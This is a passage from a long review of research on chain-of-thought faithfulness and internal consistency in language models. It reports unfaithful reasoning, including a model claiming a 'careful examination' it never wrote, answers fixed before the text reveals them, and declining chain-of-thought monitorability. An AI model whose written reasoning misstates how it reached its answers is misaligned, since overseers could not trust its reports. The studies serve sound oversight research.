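In one of their examples, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from the fact that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In a solution like this, a sentence that proposes checking the 20 could determine the final answer, while the arithmetic of the check would follow almost automatically.

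*Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often regenerate a removed idea later in the solution, so removing an important sentence and rerunning once may make it look unimportant. The study proposes a stricter measure that keeps the sentence's content out of the entire chain.

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and left out sentences written after it had settled on an answer. The results therefore show that a single sentence can decide the answer when the outcome is uncertain, but not how often the outcome is uncertain.

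The researchers also found attention heads, which they call receiver heads, that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads tended to attend to the same sentences, mainly plans, doubts and checks. Their attention was more concentrated in the reasoning model than in its base model, and switching them off reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads. This suggests that training for reasoning strengthens the parts of the model that attend to its own written steps.

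### Contradictory answers to natural questions

Planted hints and edited chains are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful chains in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. The pairs covered topics such as places, books and film release dates. They tested 15 frontier models and a base model, collecting ten answers to each question.

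One pair of questions compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly from their hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that places on different continents are not south of each other in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126 of 200.

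A single contradiction could be chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of that type had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points, and the correct answer to the question with lower accuracy had to go against that lean.

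| Model | Pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (instruction-tuned) | 2.09% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

Claude's low rate is partly due to refusals. For 27.1% of the questions, it said in at least one of its ten short-budget answers that it did not have enough information. With a much longer budget, it refused less and sometimes invented facts to support a yes or a no, which raised its rate slightly. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, so a rate of one or two per cent could be partly an artefact.

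The chains in a contradictory pair may both be faithful. A change in wording might make a model recall a different release date for the same film, and each chain could then accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In about half of the contradictory pairs, the models changed their facts but not their method of argument. But in a median of 18% of pairs, they kept the same facts and changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river, and differences in recall cannot explain those. Probes could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no before the model had written any steps.

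The test cannot show that the other chains are faithful either, because a model that answers both questions correctly may still have reached its answers in a way its steps do not describe. Arcuschin and colleagues accept this and say that they measure "behavioural faithfulness" rather than faithfulness to the internal computation.

### Right answers from invalid steps

The same study examined solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American mathematics competition for undergraduates. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and searched them for plainly illogical steps that the model presented as sound. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every exponent *n* for which *2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ* has a solution in positive whole numbers. It tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and then stated that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out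 every *n* from 2 upwards. The conclusion was right, but the solution contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

Reasoning models took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers. The shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated new solutions to problems that had produced a shortcut, 65% contained one again, compared with 18.8% in general.

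An invalid step can still be faithful. Claude may really have guessed the general rule from one failed case, and a reader can see that from the solution. Its claim to have examined the constraints carefully is unfaithful. Either way, the written argument does not support the answer, so the model must have guessed it or found it through computation that it did not write down. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models also gave correct paths after invalid logs, but those models were small and trained on a single task.

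This also happens on problems below competition level. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined school mathematics, where each step is easy to check, and found that correct answers often followed invalid chains of reasoning, especially on the harder problems.

### Answers that exist before the text states them

A model's activations may contain its final answer before its text shows which answer it will give. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS. At different points in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe on the activations, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and with a monitor given only the text.

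The probe could identify the answer far earlier than the monitor, especially on easy exam questions that mainly require recall. Boppana and colleagues call the text after that point performative, because the model keeps writing steps without revealing the answer it is already confident in. On difficult science questions that take several inferences, they found what they call genuine reasoning.

Another experiment suggests that much of the later text was unnecessary. When the researchers ended the chain as soon as the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. So on the science questions, the models usually wrote most of the chain before the probe became confident.

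Expressions such as "wait" and "aha" appeared almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large change in the model's preferred answer. This counts against Kambhampati and colleagues' claim that nothing inside a model corresponds to such words. However, the comparison is between whole responses, so it does not show that the change happened at the same moment as the word, or which caused the other.

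### Comparing the text with the activations

None of these tests shows whether the steps describe the computation. To find out, researchers need to compare what the model writes with what its activations represent as it writes. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this for different types of step in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They had GPT-5 label passages in correct solutions as one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, making a deduction or doing arithmetic. GPT-5's labels matched those chosen by most human annotators in 64 of 84 cases. The researchers then tested whether the model's activations distinguished the operations.

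The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen passage of the right type above one of another type, so guessing gives 0.5. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier using the activations scored 0.937, compared with 0.849 using only the words and 0.718 using only the passage's position in the solution. The model also represented the same word differently depending on the operation it was part of. Its activations therefore differ between writing a deduction and recalling a formula, and the choice of words does not seem to explain the whole difference.

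The text classifiers ignored word order, though, so stronger ones might have closed some of the gap. The result also concerns only the type of step. A model could be in a "deduction" state while writing a deduction that did not influence its answer.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the content of a model's activations with the content of its written steps. They used Anthropic's Jacobian lens to read the activations at many layers and points along the chain, and converted the written words into the same form. The internal and written content developed more similarly in chains that a benchmark labelled faithful, particularly near the end.

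To turn this into a detector, they took faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question, subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other, and found the words that best matched the difference. Faithful chains were more strongly linked to words about the problem and, later, to words about checking. Unfaithful chains lost their link to words about the problem early and were more strongly linked to words about explaining and reporting. They then used a simple classifier based on these patterns to judge whether new chains were faithful.

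Averaged over five datasets, the classifier was right 74.9% of the time for Qwen3 and 73.7% for Llama 3.1, with faithful and unfaithful chains counting equally. The best alternative methods reached 65.5% and 64.4%. On a set of difficult biology questions, a language model that read only Qwen3's text scored 44.4%, worse than guessing, while one version of the classifier scored 60.3%.

Activations therefore contain information about faithfulness that is hard to get from the text. But the detector is wrong about a quarter of the time, and it was trained on labels that someone had to assign without knowing the model's computation. If the chains labelled unfaithful also tended to be less confident or more often wrong, the detector could be picking up those differences instead of unfaithfulness.

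Gurnee and colleagues' swaps in Claude suggest a more direct test. If a model writes "the animal that spins webs is a spider" and then answers "8", a researcher could replace "spider" with "ant" in the activations at that sentence without changing the text. If the answer becomes "6", the written step named the concept that the answer depended on. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reread the written word or found the answer by another route, and the researcher would have to change the word as well to find out which.

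### Easy and hard problems

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how hard their questions are. A model that can solve a problem in a single pass does not need the written steps, so its answer will stay the same when steps are removed or mistakes are added. On harder problems, the model needs intermediate results that it cannot compute in that pass, and its own text is the obvious place to get them. Baherwani and colleagues cite a version of this argument by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, who accept that chains of thought may be unfaithful in simple settings but hold that complex problems often require models to write their reasoning down.

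Difficulty depends on the model as well as the problem. Lanham and colleagues had models of several sizes add between 2 and 16 numbers. Each model relied on its written steps less when there were fewer numbers to add, and larger models relied on them less than smaller ones did on the same sum. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, writing out the steps also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

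On harder problems, a model depends more on its written steps but also makes more mistakes in them, so its chains are not more faithful in every sense. The invalid steps in school mathematics were more common on harder problems, and the study of confirmation bias found more unfaithful chains where the model had only a weak initial preference. These results are compatible with the cutting tests, because a wrong step can still influence the answer.

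Ordinary improvements in pretraining make written steps unnecessary for more problems, even if nobody trains the model to reason silently. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when their base model predicts text with lower perplexity. They also found that some changes to the architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and reasoning without written steps.

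Models have improved faster with written reasoning than without it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people. It finds that the length of task models can complete without written steps doubles about once a year. An earlier study of software tasks with written steps found a doubling every 182 days. At those rates, after two years models could complete tasks about 4 times as long without written steps and 16 times as long with them. The two trends come from different kinds of task, so the comparison is rough, but Redwood attributes most gains in capability since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A 2023 result about which questions need a chain of thought is therefore out of date for current models, but the hardest problems that models can solve probably depend on written steps as much as before.

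### Hidden causes and necessary steps

If a chain is unfaithful, something other than the stated steps helped determine the answer, but it need not have been reasoning. In Arcuschin and colleagues' contradictory pairs, it seems to have been a preference for the word "yes" over "no", or the reverse. Correct answers to Putnam problems are better evidence of hidden inference, because the researchers left out questions whose answers are easy to guess.

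Even clear evidence of hidden inference would not show whether a separate faculty or general-purpose parts of the network had carried it out. Boppana and colleagues' probe would detect an early answer in either case.

If the answer depends on the written steps, both views face a different problem. When replacing one sentence changes the final answer, as in Bogdan and colleagues' reruns, explaining that task takes more than an account of a single pass through the model. The faculty view can allow for this if the same parts of the model write each step and read it back. The coordination view can treat the text as another way for general-purpose parts to exchange results. That would fit the finding that removing the J-space did less harm when Claude wrote out its working.

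The receiver heads offer a way to compare these two versions. Bogdan and colleagues studied them in solutions to mathematics problems, where they seem to help the model find the sentences that matter. A researcher could switch them off while the model summarises a long report or follows the plot of a novel. If the model still did those tasks well, the heads might be reserved for reasoning. If it did those tasks badly too, the heads would be general-purpose parts that find important sentences in any text.

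## Whether internal agreement produces correct answers

The coordination view holds that general-purpose parts carry out all of a model's inference and that it matters whether they agree. The first claim could be true without the second. If the second is true, making the parts agree more should improve the model's answers. Most of the evidence concerns a weaker claim, that agreement and correct answers tend to occur together, which would also be true if agreement were a by-product of having found the answer.

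### Reading an answer from every layer

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, proposed a way to measure agreement among layers. They gave true-or-false questions to four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and let them write a chain of thought. At the position of the answer, they used the logit lens to see which answer each layer favoured. Some layers lean towards one answer whatever the question, so the researchers adjusted each layer to favour both answers equally often. The score is the share of earlier layers that favour the same answer as the last one:

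*internal consistency = 1/(L − 1) × Σ [answer at layer ℓ = answer at layer L]*

Here *L* is the number of layers, the sum runs over all layers before the last, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

The researchers then sampled several chains for each question and added up the scores of the chains that gave the same answer. Suppose a model with five layers writes three chains for the height puzzle:

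| Chain | Layers 1 to 4 favour | Layer 5 favours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ana, Ana, Ana, Ana | Ana | 1.00 |
| Second | Ana, Ana, Ana, Cy | Cy | 0.25 |
| Third | Ana, Ana, Cy, Cy | Cy | 0.50 |

A plain vote picks Cy by two to one, while the weighted vote picks Ana by 1.00 to 0.75. The weighting helps here only because the steadiest chain is right. If the steadiest chain had ended in "Cy" and the other two in "Ana", the same rule would have overturned a correct majority.

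With 40 chains per question, the weighted vote beat a single chain by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of that gain came from voting, since the weighted vote beat a plain vote by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. Xie and colleagues increased the margin over a plain vote to between 1.5 and 2.3 points by learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 questions with known answers. But these learned weights reflect which layers predict correct answers, not just how many layers agree.

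Chains of thought that ended in wrong answers typically had lower internal consistency, meaning less agreement among the model's layers. But writing a chain of thought improved accuracy while lowering internal consistency. If agreement among layers produced correct answers, a method that improves answers should not reduce that agreement. Xie and colleagues suggest that mistaken steps in some chains interfere with the later layers.

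### Tokens that settle late

In newer models, by contrast, less agreement among layers went with better answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, studied reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. For every token in a chain of reasoning, they found the first layer whose probabilities came close to those of the last layer. They calculated the share of tokens for which that layer was in the last 15% of layers. Chains with a larger share were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and test.

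The two findings are compatible because Xie and colleagues measured only the answer token. Words such as "and" tend to settle early, while the number after an equals sign tends to settle late, so a chain with many late tokens may just contain more calculation. The layers can still agree on the answer once the calculation is done. In one solution that Chen and colleagues show, the answer "13" settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it, as expected if agreement follows from having an answer.

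The correlations are also rough, since each compares only five groups of chains. The groups pool chains from all the questions in a test, so differences between easy and hard questions may explain part of the correlations. It is better to compare chains for the same question. Chen and colleagues did this by taking a vote among only the half of the chains with the most late tokens. The result matched or beat an ordinary vote on four tests with two models. The largest gain was 3.4 points, or about one problem in a competition of 30. They ranked the chains by their first 50 tokens, so the measure may reflect how a chain starts more than how the model works out the answer.

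### Agreement after the answer arrives

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, looked for the layer at which a model's answer appears. He asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer, he averaged the activations of the questions that received it, then checked at each layer which average was closest to a new question's activations. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the closest average matched the model's eventual answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. All four models showed such a jump from one layer to the next.

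Near the end of the network, the averages identified the model's own answer 86% to 94% of the time, but averages built from the true answers identified the true answer only 61% to 75% of the time. The later layers therefore reflect the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is right. Rana shifted late activations from the average for a wrong answer to the average for the right one, which corrected 83% to 97% of the mistakes. Shifting them towards a third answer worked about as well, but the same shifts before the jump had almost no effect.

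If most layers after the jump favour one answer, a consistency score mainly measures how early that answer appeared. An early answer may be a useful sign of confidence even if agreement between layers isn't what makes it correct. However, the questions required recall rather than a chain of inferences, and an answer that depends on several steps might appear more gradually.

Huginn-3.5B, which runs the same block of layers 32 times before it answers, is a closer match for the connectionist networks that settle on an answer. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) ran it on the same problem from different random starting activations. Runs that ended in right answers tended to converge on similar activations, while runs that ended in wrong answers were more scattered. A classifier could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly on school mathematics and fairly well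 on programming, and using the classifier to choose among runs improved the results. But the experiment only selected runs and didn't change them, so it can't show that making a bad run converge would correct its answer. Runs with right answers may be more similar simply because there are fewer ways to get a problem right than wrong.

### Voting among sampled answers

Majority voting uses agreement without looking inside the network. The model answers the same question many times, with random sampling, and the most common answer wins. If there are two possible answers and each chain is right with probability *p*, the chance that a majority of three is right is

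*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

Suppose there are two possible answers and each chain independently reaches the correct one with probability *p*. When *p* = 0.6, a majority vote is correct about 65% of the time with three chains and about 98% with 101. When *p* = 0.4, the figures are about 35% and 2%. With many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. Adding votes makes the model's most probable answer more likely to win, but that answer can be wrong.

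The gains can still be large. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a vote among 48 chains raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B from 62.6% to 80.0% on one mathematics competition, but only from 69.9% to 73.8% on graduate-level science. The science questions were multiple-choice, so wrong votes could be split among only a few options.

The model writes each reasoning chain without access to the others, so agreement among them cannot have helped it write any of them. Voting only selects among the finished answers, and is therefore weak evidence that reasoning is coordination among interacting parts of a network.

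### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Unlike voting, training on agreement changes the model. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a question without a known answer and is then rewarded for those that match the majority answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) report in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this method raised the majority-vote accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from 66.4% to 85.2% on a set of 500 problems. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before.

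This is evidence that training for agreement can improve answers, but the improvement might come from answers the model already favoured. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens to a single problem. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, the best possible response to one round of rewards changes it to

*p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)*

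where a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its previous behaviour. With *β* = 1, a majority answer at 60% rises to 80% after one round and 92% after two. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but it heads in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority is right.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

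Training on many problems together can do more than training on each alone. Wilson and colleagues calculate that a problem's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, because every problem in the batch changes the same weights. Updates from wrong majority answers tend to point in unrelated directions and cancel out, while updates from correct ones share a direction. In one experiment, the researchers reversed about 20% of correct rewards. The expected direction of training stayed the same when they chose the rewards at random, but its similarity to the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29 when they chose by response length.

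Training can therefore correct answers that the model did not favour. A four-billion-parameter model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult problems, and after 20 training steps on other problems it was right on 13 of them. But over the full set of 500 problems, training on majority votes raised majority accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models, of which this is one, can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so part of the gain from majority votes may not depend on agreement.

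### Collapse onto confident wrong answers

When He and colleagues trained a model on the majority votes among its own attempts, it at first improved about as much as one trained on correct answers. With longer training, its attempts kept agreeing more, but its accuracy fell. Accuracy declined in nearly every setting they tried, after about 1,000 steps in the most stable ones. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), training on majority votes also collapsed for a small general model on science questions, but it stayed stable for a model specialised in mathematics on mathematics questions.

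Errors that many problems share may explain the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that a bias that affects all answers in the same way, such as favoring one number, gains support from every problem at once. It does not cancel out as scattered errors do. One remedy is to bring in information from outside the model, as in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where checks with external tools can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes.

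Entropy minimisation rewards confidence in each token instead of agreement between attempts. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 if their probabilities are 90% and 10%, and zero if the model is certain. The reward for a text of *T* tokens is

*reward = −(1/T) Σ Hₜ*

where *Hₜ* is the entropy at token *t*. Repeated phrases are easy to predict and so earn a high reward. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way ended up repeating themselves. A related reward, the probability of the whole text, made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability.

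These failures rule out the simple claim that more agreement produces more correct answers. But none of these rewards measures agreement between the parts of a model that hold intermediate results, so the coordination view could still be right about that narrower kind.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, looks for agreement among a model's judgements on different examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label claims as true or false without any outside answers, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Each possible set of labels *D* gets the score

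*U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)*

Here *xᵢ* is a claim and *yᵢ* is its label. The sum is high if a base model can confidently predict each label from all the other labelled claims. *I(D)* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both labelled true, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

There are too many possible sets of labels to check, as in Thagard and Verbeurgt's account of coherence, so ICM searches only some of them. It starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if it falls, though less often as the search goes on.

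Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |
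| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic model, which was trained to rate responses.

Wen and colleagues came close to separating the effects of agreement and accuracy by comparing ICM's labels with a second set that had the same share of errors, placed at random. ICM's labels gave better results. This suggests that coherence helped even when accuracy was equal, perhaps because the labels matched a concept the model already had. However, the two sets also contained different mistakes, which could have contributed to the difference in results. The agreement was also among labels for different examples,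 not among the parts of a network during one inference.

The same experiments show that coherent labels can be wrong. The people who guessed who wrote the blog posts never contradicted themselves but were right only 60% of the time. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because nothing led the model to group poems that way. Without the check for contradictions, ICM almost always gave every response pair in the helpfulness task the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

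### Disguised planning problems

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for a kind of agreement that develops while a model reasons. They used puzzles in which the model must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Disguised versions replace the usual terms with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack" and being on top of something might become "craves". The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of those in one disguised version.

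The researchers gave the actions 15 different sets of names and averaged the activations for each action at different points in the chain of thought. As QwQ wrote, its representations of the same action under different names became more similar, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Its representations of different actions became less similar. The base model showed much the same change when it read QwQ's text, so training for reasoning did not create this ability.

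To test whether the change helps, Kharlapenko and colleagues took representations from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the early part of other solutions:

*new activation = ⅔ × old activation + ⅓ × late representation*

They then rescaled the result to its original length. From about the middle layers onwards, this improved accuracy more than adding random vectors did. Representations averaged over all the disguises worked best. Accuracy rose by only a few points on average, but by up to 10 points for some disguises. In the earliest layers, random vectors helped too, perhaps by weakening the misleading everyday meanings of the words.

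Two further tests compared the correct averaged vectors with shuffled ones, in which each action received another action's vector. Replacing the activations with the correct vectors gave better accuracy than using shuffled ones. Subtracting the correct vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. But the model still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when every action received the same vector, so it can't depend heavily on keeping these representations distinct.

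This is causal evidence that refined representations help, but it does not show that agreement helps, because the added vectors carry content. A vector that represents picking up a block gives the model the meaning of "attack" in the puzzle, and that alone could explain the improvement.

The evidence from Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, is only correlational. They found that a model's activations stay close to a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold, as it writes. They then gave each model the score

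*log(D_vocabulary) × V / e^(0.1 × D_path)*

where *D_vocabulary* is the number of dimensions that the vectors for its vocabulary effectively use, *D_path* is the same number for its activations as it writes, and *V* measures how much those activations vary. The ranking by this score correlated above 0.9 with rankings on standard tests. Ma and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they describe the score as "descriptive and correlational". The formula for *V* includes the width of the activations, which is greater in larger models, so the score may partly track size. It also measures compactness, and a compact path need not be one on which different parts agree.

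### Changing agreement and nothing else

An experiment to test whether internal agreement causes correct answers would have to change how well the model's parts agree without changing what they represent or how much computation the model does. Steering the model towards an answer adds content to its representations, and training it on agreement can change the whole network.

The conflicting patch proposed earlier for the height puzzle can be extended into such a test. After finding two groups of parts that carry the order of heights, a researcher would patch them with the two orders in all four combinations:

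| | Second group carries Ana, Ben, Cy | Second group carries Ana, Cy, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First group carries Ana, Ben, Cy | Agree | Conflict |
| First group carries Ana, Cy, Ben | Conflict | Agree |

Each group carries each order in two of the four runs, and every run uses the same layers and the same number of tokens. The effect of agreement is

*½ × (sum of the scores when the groups agree − sum of the scores when they conflict)*

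where the score is the model's score for "Ana" minus its score for the next-best name. If the scores are 4 and 4 when the groups agree and 1 and 1 when they conflict, the effect is 3. If the groups contribute independently, it is zero. Every patched activation should come from a separate run, even when the groups agree, so that any disruption from patching is similar throughout. The rest of the network also carries an order, so she should repeat the test starting from each prompt.

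A positive result would show that artificial conflict does harm. To test whether agreement can also correct mistakes, she could look for puzzles of this kind that the model gets wrong and in which the two groups already carry different orders. She would then patch one group to match the other. Since Ana is tallest in both orders, the coordination view predicts more correct answers whichever order she chooses. If answers improve only when she uses the order stated in the prompt, the improvement comes from the content rather than the agreement.
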